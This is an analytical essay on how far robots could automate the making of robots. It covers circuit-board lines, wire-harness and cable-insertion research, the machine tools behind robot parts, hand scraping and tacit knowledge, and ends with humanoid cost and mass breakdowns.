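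Eyou, apparently the robot joint maker that Gasgoo calls Yiyou, claims to have automated every step after the circuit board arrives. It opened a line in Shanghai that assembles, calibrates and tests complete joints without manual work, with an initial capacity of 100,000 joints a year, according to *Fully Automated Robot Joint Line Goes Live in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026). The claim covers the line itself, and Eyou gives no headcount for loading, maintenance or repair.

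### Amberg and Beijing

The Amberg plant makes Simatic controllers, small industrial computers that run factory machines. Siemens says that machines and robots handle 75% of the value chain there on their own. The plant makes about 17 million products a year in more than 1,000 variants. About 2,800 Simatic components control its own production, so the plant makes part of its own control system, a small example of a closed loop.

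People still do a good deal of work there. The Amberg site has two factories with about 4,500 employees, roughly 2,400 of them in the Smart Infrastructure division, according to Evertiq (2026). If the other 2,100 all worked on the controllers, each product would take about 12 minutes of labour. This estimate is rough because the 2,100 may include product developers and other office staff. Siemens plans a new factory at Amberg with driverless transport and humanoid robots.

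Xiaomi's figures are for phones, which need much more assembly after the board is finished. Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, based on a tour at the company's invitation, gives an automation rate of 81%. The line on the tour ran from board testing to final inspection, so the 81% may not include surface-mount assembly. Each line still has 220 employees, but it makes 600 phones an hour, while a conventional line needs 450 people to make 300. If all the employees on a line work at the same time, labour falls from 90 minutes per phone to 22.

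Some of Xiaomi's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Duc reports that the factory runs 11 lines around the clock. At 600 phones an hour each, those lines would make almost 58 million phones a year, but Xiaomi puts the factory's full capacity at just over 10 million.

An automation rate also depends on how the work is divided into steps. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) cites an estimate that phone assembly has 70 to 80 handling steps, of which people do 50 to 55. The automated steps include placement, soldering and optical inspection. Schmidt counts more than 200 steps at Xiaomi, so the two automation percentages are not comparable, just as closure ratios are not comparable when they are based on different ways of counting parts.

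### A million boards or a hundred

Setting up a line for a new board means loading the right reels, fitting a stencil, choosing a program and checking the first boards. Suppose this takes one person two hours, during which the line stands still. For a batch of *N* boards, the set-up labour per board is 120 / *N* minutes.

| Batch size | Set-up labour per board | Share of the time that the line is producing |
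|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 seconds | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 seconds | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 seconds | Almost 100% |

In a long run, replacing empty reels takes more labour than the set-up. If an average reel holds 5,000 parts and takes a minute to change, the 118-part board needs only about 1.4 seconds of reel-changing. The same board takes about fifty times as much labour when made a hundred at a time, not counting the work of adding the through-hole parts.

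Robots for those parts have the same problem. Piotr Owczarek, who runs the Polish automation company AIRob, says in Evertiq's *Automation without perfection* (2026) that his earlier projects always replaced one operator with "one robot and an engineer". Manufacturers told him they could finish a year's order of 100 units before anyone had set up the robot. His company now sells movable robot cells that use cameras to find parts in varying positions. In Evertiq's *From rigidity to agility* (2026), he says that adding a new product to its inspection system takes five to 15 minutes. If that holds in ordinary factories, it removes much of the disadvantage of small batches, at least for inspection.

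Amberg shows that a large plant can automate despite constant changes. It has 350 production changeovers a day, according to Smart Industry's *A factory of the future...in Amberg*, which works out to between 130 and 200 products per changeover. But its products are all related, and Siemens designs them itself.

CircuitHub, an American assembler, builds unrelated designs for outside customers. According to its *On-demand circuit board assembly*, magnetically levitated carriers in its Massachusetts factory move each board along its own route between robots that print, place, solder and inspect, so changing products doesn't stop a whole line. The system can't handle the smallest parts and works best for boards with few through-hole parts. CircuitHub sends orders that need a lot of hand placement or finishing to a conventional line. Udinmwen reports that the company claims to be faster than suppliers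 in Shenzhen, though it charges more.

In Andrew (2026), *CircuitHub raises $28M to accelerate electronics production from months to days*, the company's chief executive calls the system "fully automated, teleoperated 24/7 by a remote team", which means people still help to run it. He also says that labour makes up 90% of the cost of assembling varied small batches in the United States, which explains why a company would build such a complicated factory. The factory would fail Cotra's test of doing without people unless AI took over the remote operators' work. They already do that work through a computer, so it should be easier to hand over to AI than soldering by hand.

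### Which kind of boards do robots need?

Joint boards for humanoids are already close to the easy case, because a robot can use the same board in many joints, so even a modest number of robots needs a large batch. At one board every 15 seconds, the line could supply Eyou's initial capacity of 100,000 joints a year in less than three weeks. Even if Eyou changed its design every three months, it would make 25,000 boards of each version.

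Some humanoid makers may be well past that volume. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that PrimeBOT raised its capacity from 10 to 240 robots a day in 37 days and has built 10,000. At 23 joint boards per robot, making 240 robots a day would keep one board line busy for 23 hours a day. These figures need some caution because Xinhua, a state news agency, also says PrimeBOT built its latest 5,000 robots in two weeks, or about 357 a day, which is more than the stated capacity.

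Each robot needs only one main computer board, and designs still vary between makers. Boards for the equipment used in production, such as grinding machines, furnaces and test rigs, are a harder case because they are needed in small numbers. A maker that sells a few hundred machines a year needs only a few hundred of each board, and old machines need even fewer replacements. A robot workforce that had automated only long production runs could make its own joint boards but might struggle to repair the grinder that makes its gears. Machine builders already reduce this variety by buying standard controllers like those from Amberg, so one board design can serve many kinds of machine.

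## Why are cables and other flexible parts still fitted by hand?

Cables usually carry power and data to the circuit board in a robot's joint. Machines have cut wires and attached metal ends to them for decades, but people still do most of the routing, bundling and plugging in. These steps are hard for robots because a loose cable changes shape whenever something touches it, and a robot can rarely see the whole cable. In recent experiments, robots fitted cables in most attempts, but seldom reliably enough for a factory. Designing products with fewer loose cables may help more than improving the robots.

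### From reel to harness

Most published figures on wire harnesses come from the car industry, whose harnesses are much larger than a robot's but are made in the same steps. The table is based on Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Harness Automation* and a description of board work in Assembly Magazine.

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and stripping | A blade cuts wire from a reel and removes insulation from the ends | Machines |
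| Crimping | A press squeezes a metal terminal onto each bare end | Machines |
| Filling connectors | Terminals click into holes in a plastic housing | Machines for many separate wires, people for ribbon cables |
| Routing | Wires follow a full-size drawing around pins on a board | People |
| Taping and clips | Tape and clips hold the bundle in shape | Mostly people |
| Testing | A tester sends current through every wire | A machine, after people plug in the harness |
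| Installation | The harness goes into the product and its plugs into their sockets | People |

Routing is slow partly because workers have to keep checking where each wire starts and ends. For large car harnesses, the boards may hang from a conveyor that moves at a fixed pace, as in the plant Abonyi and Ruppert studied in *Monitoring Activity During Wire Harness Assembly*.

The automatic steps work well even in small firms. At one radio equipment maker, cutting and stripping machines reduced wire production time by 77%, according to Assembly Magazine's *Case Studies in Wire Harness Assembly*. The share of harnesses that failed inspection fell from one in 15 to fewer than one in 100, and the remaining faults came from assembly workers.

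The best available figure for the manual share comes from Ingo Busche of Audi, who told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that automation covers no more than about 10% of the work in large parts of wiring harness production and installation. Siemens says 80–85% of a harness is handmade in *How to improve wiring harness manufacturing efficiency*, a blog post that gives no source. Assembly Magazine attributes up to 95% of the cost to manual labour, a figure that presumably excludes the copper and connectors. Robot makers don't appear to have published a comparable figure, but their smaller production runs make special machines harder to justify.

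Harness makers look for countries with low wages, and those wages weaken the case for automation. Yazaki, one of the largest, has 218,566 employees in 46 countries and also relies on subcontractors and home workers, according to Response.jp's *矢崎総業の新拠点「Innovation Hub* (2026). The company is trying out humanoid robots, but only for picking and setting out parts, because it doesn't expect robots to fully replace skilled workers yet. It also records those workers' movements with cameras and sensors, and hopes to have robots that reproduce them by 2029 or 2030.

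### Why a cable is harder than a bracket

A rigid bracket's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, three for each. If a fixture holds the bracket in the same place every time, a robot arm can repeat a recorded movement. A cable takes far more numbers to describe. *CableVLA* (2026) simulates a 9 mm cable as 77 short, stiff pieces connected end to end by 76 ball joints. Each joint can turn in three directions, so the cable's shape alone takes 228 numbers.

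Cameras capture only part of this shape. The gripper covers the section closest to the connector, other cables get in the way, and depth cameras measure thin or shiny wires poorly. *WireCraft* (2026) tested robot control programs on a simulated Ethernet-style plug. A program given the wire's exact position inserted the plug reliably. Programs relying on camera images often brought the plug to within 2 cm of the socket but then failed to insert it, even with 3 mm of clearance.

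Contact also changes how a cable moves. If a robot pulls a cable around a corner, friction makes the pull on its side larger than the tension on the far side:

*T*₂ = *T*₁ × e^(*μφ*),

where *φ* is the total angle of the bends in radians and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. With *μ* = 0.3, four right-angle bends multiply the necessary pull by 6.6. A robot that feels the pull increase can't easily tell whether the cable has snagged or just gone around another corner. When the cable slips, the slack can jump to a different place.

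Pushing is worse, because a wire buckles. If a robot grips a wire at a distance *L* behind its tip, the largest force it can push with is roughly

*F* = π²*S* / (4*L*²),

where *S* is the wire's bending stiffness. For a thin signal wire with seven copper strands, each 0.16 mm thick, that is about 0.6 newtons at 10 mm and 0.16 newtons at 20 mm. A terminal usually needs more force than this to click into its housing, so the robot has to grip very close to the tip. Nissan and the University of Tennessee got a robot to insert a 1.6 mm terminal repeatedly into a 1.8 mm opening. The job became much harder as the connector filled up, because the wires already in place left less room.

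On a finished harness, the robot can hold the rigid plastic plug instead of the cable. Some car makers forbid gripping the cable because that could damage it. But the cable still pulls on the plug, and the robot needs to sense whether the plug is sliding in or has caught on an edge.

### Robots that thread and plug

*A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Vision Applications in Robotized Wire Harness* (2023) reported that nobody had yet seen a practical automated system for the final assembly of wire harnesses in real production. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025) still described installation in cars as largely manual.

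Researchers have made more progress on single steps. In *SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an arm learned to thread cables through U-shaped clips. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) covers car connectors, and *GaP* (2026) covers USB-C plugs. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), an arm unplugged a fibre-optic connector, cleaned it and plugged it back in. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a purpose-built machine. On the South Korean motor line, also in the table, a robot inserted and soldered three cables per motor.

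| Test | Robot and task | Trials | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Franka arm, rope through three clips | 24 | 75% | 87 seconds |
| Kernbach and colleagues | UR5e arm, five types of car connector | 90 per type | 93% on average | 10% slower than a person steering the arm |
| *GaP* | Arm, USB-C plugs | 130 | 93% | About 30 seconds |
| He and colleagues | Franka arm, fibre-optic connector | 48 | 76% | – |
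| Choi and colleagues | Dedicated machine, six-wire ribbon cable | 80 | 84% | 33 seconds at half speed |
| Kim and colleagues | Two arms, motor cables | 324 | 99.4% | 159 seconds per motor, against 141 for workers |

Tao and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, trained their program by trial and error on thousands of simulated cables at once. In the real test, the program moves a simulated arm that can't pass through a clip or the table, and the real arm follows it. The arm threaded one clip in all 24 trials and two in 22. An earlier method threaded three clips in only 12 of 24 trials and took about 200 seconds, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the new system was given the clips' positions in advance. The new system did equally well with an Ethernet cable and a charger cable, but succeeded only 14 times with a thick HDMI cable. Most failures with several clips happened when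 the cable had to enter one at a sharp angle.

Robots succeed much more often on simpler routes. In *SymmGrid* (2026), after less than 20 minutes of practice, an arm could put a rope into one bracket about 98% of the time, but a small weight kept the rope taut, which made the task much easier. In *ImaginationPolicy* (2025), an arm placed a wire in a clamp in 87 of 100 trials. On long routes, the system in *Hierarchical DLO Routing with Reinforcement Learning and In-Context Vision-language Models* (2025) succeeded only 62.5% of the time. It sometimes stopped before the last clip or hit something while flattening the cable.

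Errors also add up. When the robot in *GaP* plugged a cable into seven ports one after another, it managed 64 of 70 insertions but completed only six of ten sequences. A 93% success rate per insertion would give about a 60% chance of completing all seven, since 0.93⁷ ≈ 0.60.

Several of these tests are easier than real work. Kernbach and colleagues did not latch the connectors or check for electrical contact, and they say their method isn't reliable enough for industry. It does allow the plug to start up to 20 mm out of place, about ten times as far as conventional search programs usually allow. In the test by He and colleagues, every other port on the board was empty, whereas cables in a real server rack can be less than a millimetre apart. Their best system used two cameras, and the version with one camera succeeded 36% of the time.

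Robots can already be quick at the hardest part of a task. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose robot model practise each of several tasks for 15 minutes to five hours. Half of its Ethernet insertions were then faster than every attempt by experts steering the robot. It had learned by itself to press and wiggle a plug that caught. But people work faster with their own hands than by steering a robot. The team also tested two of the tasks from start to finish, including fastening a zip tie, and mistakes before the hardest part, such as poor grasps, lowered the success rate.

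Touch sensing seems to help robots handle cables. In tests with friction 10% below normal, *CableVLA*, which combines cameras with touch sensors, routed cables successfully 83% of the time, compared with 53% for a camera-only model. Part of the gain came from other changes in training.

Choi and colleagues' machine avoids most of the sensing problem. It has no cameras, only simple sensors that detect when a terminal arrives. The wires in a ribbon cable are joined side by side, so moving one terminal disturbs its neighbours. The machine feeds the ribbon through a guide that spreads the terminals to the right spacing, tilts the housing against their tips to line them up, rocks it to slip them past obstructions, and clamps the cable for the final push. Someone still has to feed in each cable. All 12 terminals have to seat correctly, so 84% success per cable would mean about 98.5% per terminal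 if the terminals failed independently.

Of the systems in the table, only the one on the motor line worked in real production, and it took more than a year to develop and install. Both of its failures happened because the program registered a cable as in place too early. The cable then came loose, and a worker needed about 47 seconds to fix it. In separate trials, a large pretrained robot model did worse than the specialised program when both were trained on the same small amount of data. For now, automating a cable job seems to require months of engineering for each workstation, and none of these robots built a complete harness.

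### Cables that have to bend

A robot's own cables are harder to fit than those in a server rack, because many of them run through moving joints. Repeated bending eventually cracks copper, even if no single bend does visible damage. In a strand of diameter *d* bent to a radius *R*, the copper on the outside stretches by a fraction

*ε* = *d* / (2*R*).

Robot cables contain many fine strands because thin wires stretch less when bent and so survive far more bends. Bent to a radius of 30 mm, a strand 0.1 mm thick stretches by 0.17%, while a solid wire 1 mm thick would stretch by 1.7%. The strands have to slide past each other, since strands that stick together behave like one thick wire. The German cable maker igus (2014) adds soft damping elements and slippery layers so that the wires and the metal shield around them can move.

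A cable that runs along the axis of a hollow joint mainly twists. A joint that turns 90° each way, with 25 cm of free cable, twists it by ±360° per metre. *Nový kabel pro roboty s odolností v krutu ±360°/m* (volny.centrum.cz) reports that igus guarantees one range of cables for 10 million cycles at this limit. A joint that made one such movement every second would reach 10 million cycles in 116 days of continuous work. Most joints move less than this, but a busy robot may still need new cables before it needs new gears. Longer cables twist less per metre, but their slack takes up space and can catch on moving parts. Whoever fits the cable has to leave the right amount of slack and clamp it where it won't rub. Fanuc and Figure both changed their designs to avoid trouble with moving cables.

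Robots contain other flexible parts that are awkward to handle, although makers publish little about how they fit them:

- A rubber seal has to sit in its groove without twisting. A small nick can let oil out or dust in, and the fault may not show until much later.
- A drive belt has to stretch over its pulleys to the right tension. A fitter can check this by plucking the belt, because its pitch rises with the square root of the tension. A machine with a microphone can do the same.
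- A soft skin has to slide over a limb without wrinkling, and any touch sensors in it need wires of their own.
- A hose for coolant or compressed air springs back when bent, and its ends have to seal under pressure.

A different design eliminates some of these jobs. For example, a robot can squeeze a line of liquid sealant onto a housing so nobody has to fit a rubber ring.

### Fewer cables, or none

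Wiring harnesses can be designed to make automation easier. In Next2OEM, a research project involving Audi, the team designed the harness, the process and the machines together, with connectors that a robot can reach and wires that follow predictable routes. Busche says the demonstrator automated around 90% of production and assembly, compared with at most 10% today. That figure comes from the project itself, and the only harness described in detail is a small one for a centre console, so the wiring for a whole car would probably be harder to automate.

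Car makers are already simplifying wiring in production models. In BMW's Neue Klasse cars, devices connect to a nearby controller instead of to computers across the vehicle. This zonal wiring saves 600 metres of wire and makes the harness about 30% lighter. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026* reports that in one case Volkswagen cut manufacturing time to 18% of its previous level by replacing several connectors with a modular one. But zonal wiring needs extra controllers, each with many plugs close together. Using fewer plugs can also mean longer harnesses. Volkswagen removed six connection points from the ID. Polo by joining two harnesses into one, which leaves a longer bundle to install.

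Robot designers can reduce wiring in a similar way. Suppose an arm has seven joints, and each needs three wires for its motor and four for its encoder. If all the drive electronics are outside the arm, 49 wires must enter its base. If each joint has its own electronics, only four must enter, because two power wires and two data wires can run from joint to joint. However, this adds heat and fragile parts inside the joints, and a broken wire near the shoulder can disable the whole arm.

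A flexible printed circuit replaces loose wires with copper tracks on thin plastic film. Machines can make it much as they make circuit boards, and its predictable outline makes it easier to pick up and position. However, each design suits only one product, carries less current than thick cable, and usually must be replaced whole if a track cracks. The British company Q5D uses robots to lay wires directly onto parts such as car ceiling panels. It claims this cuts wiring costs by 30–50%, or about $200 per car, according to Wirenet's *Q5D wire harness automation technology targets 3D manufacturing shift*. Conventional methods still suit engine-bay harnesses better, and damaged wiring could mean replacing the panel too.

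Plug-in actuator modules go further, because an automatic line can connect everything inside a joint before final assembly. Rigid electrical contacts can then connect the joint as the robot bolts it on. If a robot made each connection with 99.4% success, as on the motor line, a design with 100 connections would have every connection work 55% of the time, and one with 25 connections 86% of the time. The contacts add weight and can wear as the joint vibrates. A robot could replace a whole joint far more easily than find one broken strand, but each replacement uses up a complete actuator unless someone can repair the old one.

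## Who makes the machines that make the parts?

Placement machines put the components on a robot's circuit boards, and gear cutters shape the teeth of the gears in its joints. A growing robot industry can run the existing machines for more hours a day, but once they are all at full capacity, it needs more of them. To build robots indefinitely, robots would therefore also have to build the equipment below.

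| Equipment | What it does for a robot | What its maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lathes and grinders | Shape gears, screws and bearing rings | Spindles, guideways, ball screws, controllers |
| Presses | Punch motor laminations, compact magnet powder | Heavy frames, hardened dies, large drives |
| Furnaces | Harden steel, sinter magnets | Heating elements, vacuum pumps, temperature sensors |
| Winding machines | Wind motor coils | Small motors, guides, controllers |
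| Placement machines | Put components on boards | Linear motors, cameras, guides |
| Measuring machines | Check finished parts | Granite tables, glass scales, probes |

The number of machines needed depends on how many robots are built. Suppose a million humanoids a year need 12 strain wave gears each, and cutting the teeth takes five minutes for each gear's cup and five for its ring. Fewer than 300 gear cutters, each running 7,000 hours a year, could do the work. The average machine in a sample covered by VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), a report by the German machine-tool builders' association, is worth about €700,000. At that price, the gear cutters would cost about €200 million, a third of the value of the gear-cutting and finishing machines that Germany produced in 2025. The gear cutters for 100 million humanoids a year would cost about €20 billion, or more than 30 years of that production.

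### Two steps back from a gear

The German company EMAG offers one series of lathes for turning flexsplines (the thin toothed cups in strain wave gears) and another series of machines for cutting gear teeth. A common way to cut the teeth is hobbing, which uses a rotating cutter shaped like a screw. With each turn of the cutter, the gear turns by one tooth. If the cutter runs at 1,000 revolutions per minute, a 200-tooth cup has to turn at exactly 5 revolutions per minute. If the cup lags by ten arcseconds, the teeth on a gear 60 mm across end up about 1.5 micrometres out of place.

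The gear cutter can only be this accurate if its own parts are:

- The spindle holds the cutter and spins it on precise bearings. Its maker has to grind the shaft and bearing seats, then balance the whole unit.
- The guideways keep the moving parts on a straight path. Most are hardened steel rails with carriages that roll on balls or rollers. Large suppliers include THK and NSK in Japan, HIWIN in Taiwan and Bosch Rexroth in Germany. A grinder finishes the rails, and that grinder has guideways too.
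- The controller keeps the cutter and the gear in step. Fanuc, Siemens, Mitsubishi Electric and Heidenhain are among the main suppliers.

Even specialised machine builders buy many of these parts. In 2025, the Taiwanese company Lih-Jaan launched a worm thread grinder that uses a controller and grinding software from the Swiss firm NUM. Gear Solutions' *SB Machine Tools adds Jagura and Joen Lih grinding lines* describes other grinders with Fanuc and Mitsubishi controls.

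Machine builders and robot makers sometimes need the same parts. In October 2026 HIWIN said it had begun shipping small ball screws and linear guides for the legs of an American company's humanoid, according to United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper. HIWIN was already working overtime to meet demand from chipmakers, machine builders and others. A boom in humanoids could therefore delay the machines needed to make more humanoids.

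### How a rough machine makes a precise one

Each generation of machines would be less accurate than the last if its accuracy depended only on the machines that made it. Machinists avoid this by starting from references they can make without a better machine.

The classic example is a flat surface made from three rough plates. A worker coats one plate with pigment and rubs it against another, so that colour marks the high spots, then scrapes those down. Two plates can fit each other perfectly even if one is domed and the other hollow. Three plates can't all do this. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of each plate's centre relative to its edges. Two plates fit when their heights cancel, so fitting every pair requires

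*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0,

which is possible only if all three are zero. The worker also has to turn the plates between tests, because plates with the same twist can fit each other. *The Art of Hand Scraping*, an older manual, describes the next stage, in which workers scrape straightedges and surface plates to match a known master and then use them to test other parts.

Averaging also reduces error, because a carriage on a rolling guideway rests on many balls at once. If *n* balls have independent height errors of typical size *σ*, the carriage is off by about *σ*/√*n*. With 100 balls and typical errors of 0.5 micrometres, the carriage is off by about 0.05 micrometres. Averaging can't remove an error that affects all the balls, such as a bent rail.

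A machinist can measure a machine's error with an imperfect straightedge. A gauge on the carriage runs along the straightedge and records the machine's error *m* plus the straightedge's error *s*. The machinist then turns the straightedge over and measures again, which gives *m* − *s*. Half the sum of the two readings is *m*, and half the difference is *s*. If the readings at one point are 5 and 1 micrometres, the machine is off by 3 micrometres and the straightedge by 2.

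Technicians measure distances along an axis with a laser instrument that counts wavelengths of light. If they find an error of 3 micrometres at some point, they can enter it in the controller, which then shifts the tool 3 micrometres the other way there. This compensation works only for errors that repeat. Heat is a common source of errors that change, since a steel screw half a metre long grows by about 6 micrometres for each degree it warms.

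A robot workforce would need good instruments, steady temperatures and a lot of careful measuring and correcting, but not one extremely accurate machine from which to copy all the others.

### Scraping by hand

The three-plate method relies on hand scraping, which builders also use to fit the surfaces of a machine tool. A worker cuts away the high spots with a blade, usually a few micrometres at a time, then colours the surface and checks it again. Scraping improves the fit and leaves small hollows that hold oil. Very flat metal surfaces can otherwise stick together, according to Nikon's *Scraping*. A scraper told Cutting Tool Engineering that the work takes long experience and a strong push on the blade.

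Scraping has become less common as machining has improved, according to MoldMaking Technology's *The Benefits of Hand Scraping*. Rolling guideways have also made it less important, because the carriage no longer slides directly on the machine's surface. But MTDCNC's *Is Hand Scraping still needed?* recommends it for the surfaces where the column meets the bed and for the spindle and ball screw mounts. Okuma, the Japanese builder with the 72-hour unmanned plant, scraped every machine it built, according to an Aerospace Manufacturing and Design article that appears to date from 2013. High-precision builders such as Yasda and Mitsui Seiki still advertise hand scraping, but many cheaper machines do without it. Nobody publishes how many new machines are hand-scraped.

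Nikon claims to have reproduced the skill with a laser machine. A laser can make oil pockets, but fitting two particular castings together also requires measuring where they touch and correcting them repeatedly. Builders can imitate the pattern by milling or grinding, but Modern Machine Shop warns that these methods can make castings flex and later distort.

Robots can learn related work from people. In *Robotic Grinding Skills Learning Based on Geodesic Length Dynamic Motion Primitives* (2025), a person demonstrated two grinding paths on a curved surface while the robot recorded the tool's position and angle. The robot then generated further paths to cover the whole surface. This method reproduces the movement, but scraping also requires judging from the coloured spots where to cut and when to stop. A camera can detect those spots, so robot scraping looks feasible, but each surface would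 need many rounds of cutting and checking.

### Who makes machine tools, and how long they take

The table shows VDW's preliminary figures for 2025, without parts and accessories.

| Country | Production | Share of world production | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | €27.2 billion | 36% | €8.6 billion |
| Germany | €9.5 billion | 12% | €7.1 billion |
| Japan | €7.6 billion | 10% | €5.7 billion |
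| United States | €6.2 billion | 8% | €1.5 billion |
| Italy | €5.8 billion | 8% | €3.4 billion |
| World | €76.1 billion | 100% | €40.9 billion |

China became the largest exporter of machine tools for the first time in 2025, partly by selling what VDW calls "good-enough" machines. Some of its exports come from plants in China owned by Japanese, German and Swiss companies. Value is also a poor guide to precision, because a country can make many lathes without making grinders accurate enough for the screws in humanoid joints. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* gives tolerances of a few micrometres for these screws.

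Machine tool orders rose sharply in 2026. Japanese builders took orders worth ¥1,604 billion in 2025, or about ¥134 billion a month, according to Seisanzai Japan (2026). Toyo Keizai's *〈中国AI半導体特需〉工作機械活況でシチズンマシナリーが直面する｢利益率伸び悩み｣の実態* (2026) reports a record ¥203 billion for June 2026. The lathe maker Citizen Machinery attributes its surge in orders to demand related to AI chips in China, so chip production is also competing with robots for machine tools. American orders passed $1 billion in September, twice as much as a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026). Buyers also chose somewhat simpler machines that month. The trade body AMT suggests that, if this continues, it may mean builders are running out of capacity and customers are taking whatever arrives soonest.

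Builders seldom publish delivery times for high-precision grinders, which they usually make to order, but delivery times for components give some idea of the wait. In October 2026 HIWIN quoted about six and a half months for ground ball screws and four to six months for linear guides. If a grinder builder had no screws in stock and needed three months for assembly and testing, a customer would wait more than nine months. Denain and Rivière think China could set up a robot factory in six to nine months, so the factory might have to wait for its grinders.

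### The labour in a machine tool

VDW's sample of 6,700 machines represents about half of German machine production by value, so the country probably makes around 13,400 a year. The industry has 64,500 employees. Excluding the share of output that is parts and services, that is about 3.3 person-years per machine, including design, sales and management. The figure excludes labour at suppliers, such as the makers of guides and controllers.

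A machine that needs one operator on each of two daily shifts takes about 30 person-years of labour to run over a 15-year working life. If one operator can look after ten machines, this falls to three person-years, slightly less than the labour of building the machine. With unattended machining like Fanuc's, much of the remaining labour is therefore in building and repairing the machines rather than running them.

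Installation adds to that work. Technicians level the machine on its foundation, measure and compensate for its errors, and cut test parts. German builders took in €1.5 billion from installation and repair in 2025, or 11% of their output, excluding maintenance that customers do themselves. The Swiss grinder maker Studer says that in most regions more than 70% of its machines in use have a maintenance contract, according to mfgrobots, a manufacturing website. Studer began 2026 with its largest-ever backlog of machines to overhaul.

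Small production runs make this labour hard to automate. Germany has 277 machine-tool companies with at least 50 employees. If they made all 13,400 machines, each would build about one a week on average, spread over several models. On the South Korean motor line, automating one station took more than a year. If a similar project took 2,000 hours of engineering and saved ten hours on each machine, it would recover that time only after 200 machines, or about four years of an average builder's production.

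German builders show little sign so far of needing fewer people. In 2012, about 65,000 employees produced €14.1 billion of machines, parts and services. In 2023, another busy year, almost the same number produced €15.4 billion. That is 9% more, but German consumer prices had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The machines may have become more capable, which this comparison doesn't capture.

A robot boom could change this by creating large orders for identical machines. Makers could also simplify the machines, since a grinder that makes only one size of roller screw needs fewer adjustments than one that a workshop uses for many jobs. A manufacturer can also build its own machines, as the watchmaker Citizen did. It began building machine tools in 1936 to make tiny screws and gears, and didn't sell them to others until 1961.

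### What the drawings leave out

Building a machine also requires tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often cannot explain. For example, some retiring plating workers can diagnose problems in a plating line by its sound.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the problem in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found that none of them got one to work from published articles alone. The successful groups had been in contact with people who had already built one, though such contact didn't guarantee success. One obstacle was a wire that had to be short for the laser to work. Builders who had happened to keep it short didn't know that its length mattered.

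In other cases nobody knows the missing fact. American engineers tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, after a long break. They had records of the old process and rebuilt it, but the material wasn't good enough. After years of work they found that the original ingredients had contained an impurity the product needed, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity either, so interviewing them would not have helped.

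A robot workforce could expand a working industry without understanding all of it by copying everything. Intel takes this approach when it moves a chip process to a new plant. It reproduces the old plant's equipment and settings in great detail because its engineers can't be sure which differences are harmless. Copying fails when a supplier disappears or a designer wants a different product.

AI could recover some of the missing knowledge by experiment, as Cotra expects. A standard experimental plan can screen 11 possible causes of a fault in 12 trials. If grinding and measuring a thread takes ten minutes, the whole plan takes two hours. If each trial is a day-long heat treatment, the plan takes 12 days with one furnace. Testing whether a gear lasts 10,000 hours takes nearly 14 months, even with all 12 gears running at once. Doubling the torque would shorten this to about seven weeks according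 to Harmonic Drive's formula, but the heavier load might cause failures that don't happen in normal use.

The plan also tests only causes someone has thought of, and neither the length of the wire nor the impurity would have been an obvious choice. AI could widen the search by recording far more about each trial than people normally do and comparing good products with bad ones. The work would also be much easier if companies recorded their skilled workers' adjustments and the results before those workers left. Setting up grinders and scraping surfaces should be among the easier skills to recover, because an instrument can check the result within minutes. Learning which small changes make a bearing or a magnet fail years later would be much slower.

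## How much of the chain could robots take over?

Robots that only assembled humanoids from bought parts would contribute about 15% of a finished humanoid's value. If they also made all the mechanical parts, they would contribute roughly 43%. Both figures are rough, because published cost breakdowns differ widely and few manufacturers disclose part weights.

### What a humanoid costs and weighs

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40–60% of the cost of parts, sensors at 10–20%, computing at 10–15%, and structure and batteries at 5–10% each. The parts for one robot cost between $30,000 and $150,000. Actuators account for an even larger share of the cost of cheap research robots. They make up 81% of the cost of the small humanoid that Chi and colleagues built, while motors and computers together account for 90% of the $6,000 cost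 of *ToddlerBot* (2025). Both robots have printed frames and few sensors.

Hands explain much of the spread in actuators' share of a humanoid's cost. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) cites estimates by the research firm Interact Analysis that actuators account for more than 50% of the cost of some basic humanoids without five-fingered hands, but only more than 30% in models with elaborate hands, chips and sensors. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, describes hands as the most expensive single element. The most sophisticated ones cost more than $70,000. Mass production could make parts much cheaper. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects that all the parts of an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000 in 2035, including $4,000 for actuators and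 $1,400 for hands.

Actuators also make up about half of the mass. Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026), in *Draft*, put their median share at 54% in published humanoid designs. They estimated this from the torque of each joint, using a trend from 103 commercial and research actuators:

*m* = 0.0653 × *τ*^0.666,

where *m* is the actuator's mass in kilograms and *τ* its peak torque in newton-metres. A 100 newton-metre actuator would weigh about 1.4 kg. The formula is typically off by 28%, but a real robot supports the result. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a 16 kg robot with six actuators in each leg and no arms. Each leg uses all four of its actuator types, which weigh from 251 to 1,011 grams, so the 12 actuators must make up between 42% and 61% of the robot's mass.

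### Batteries and structure

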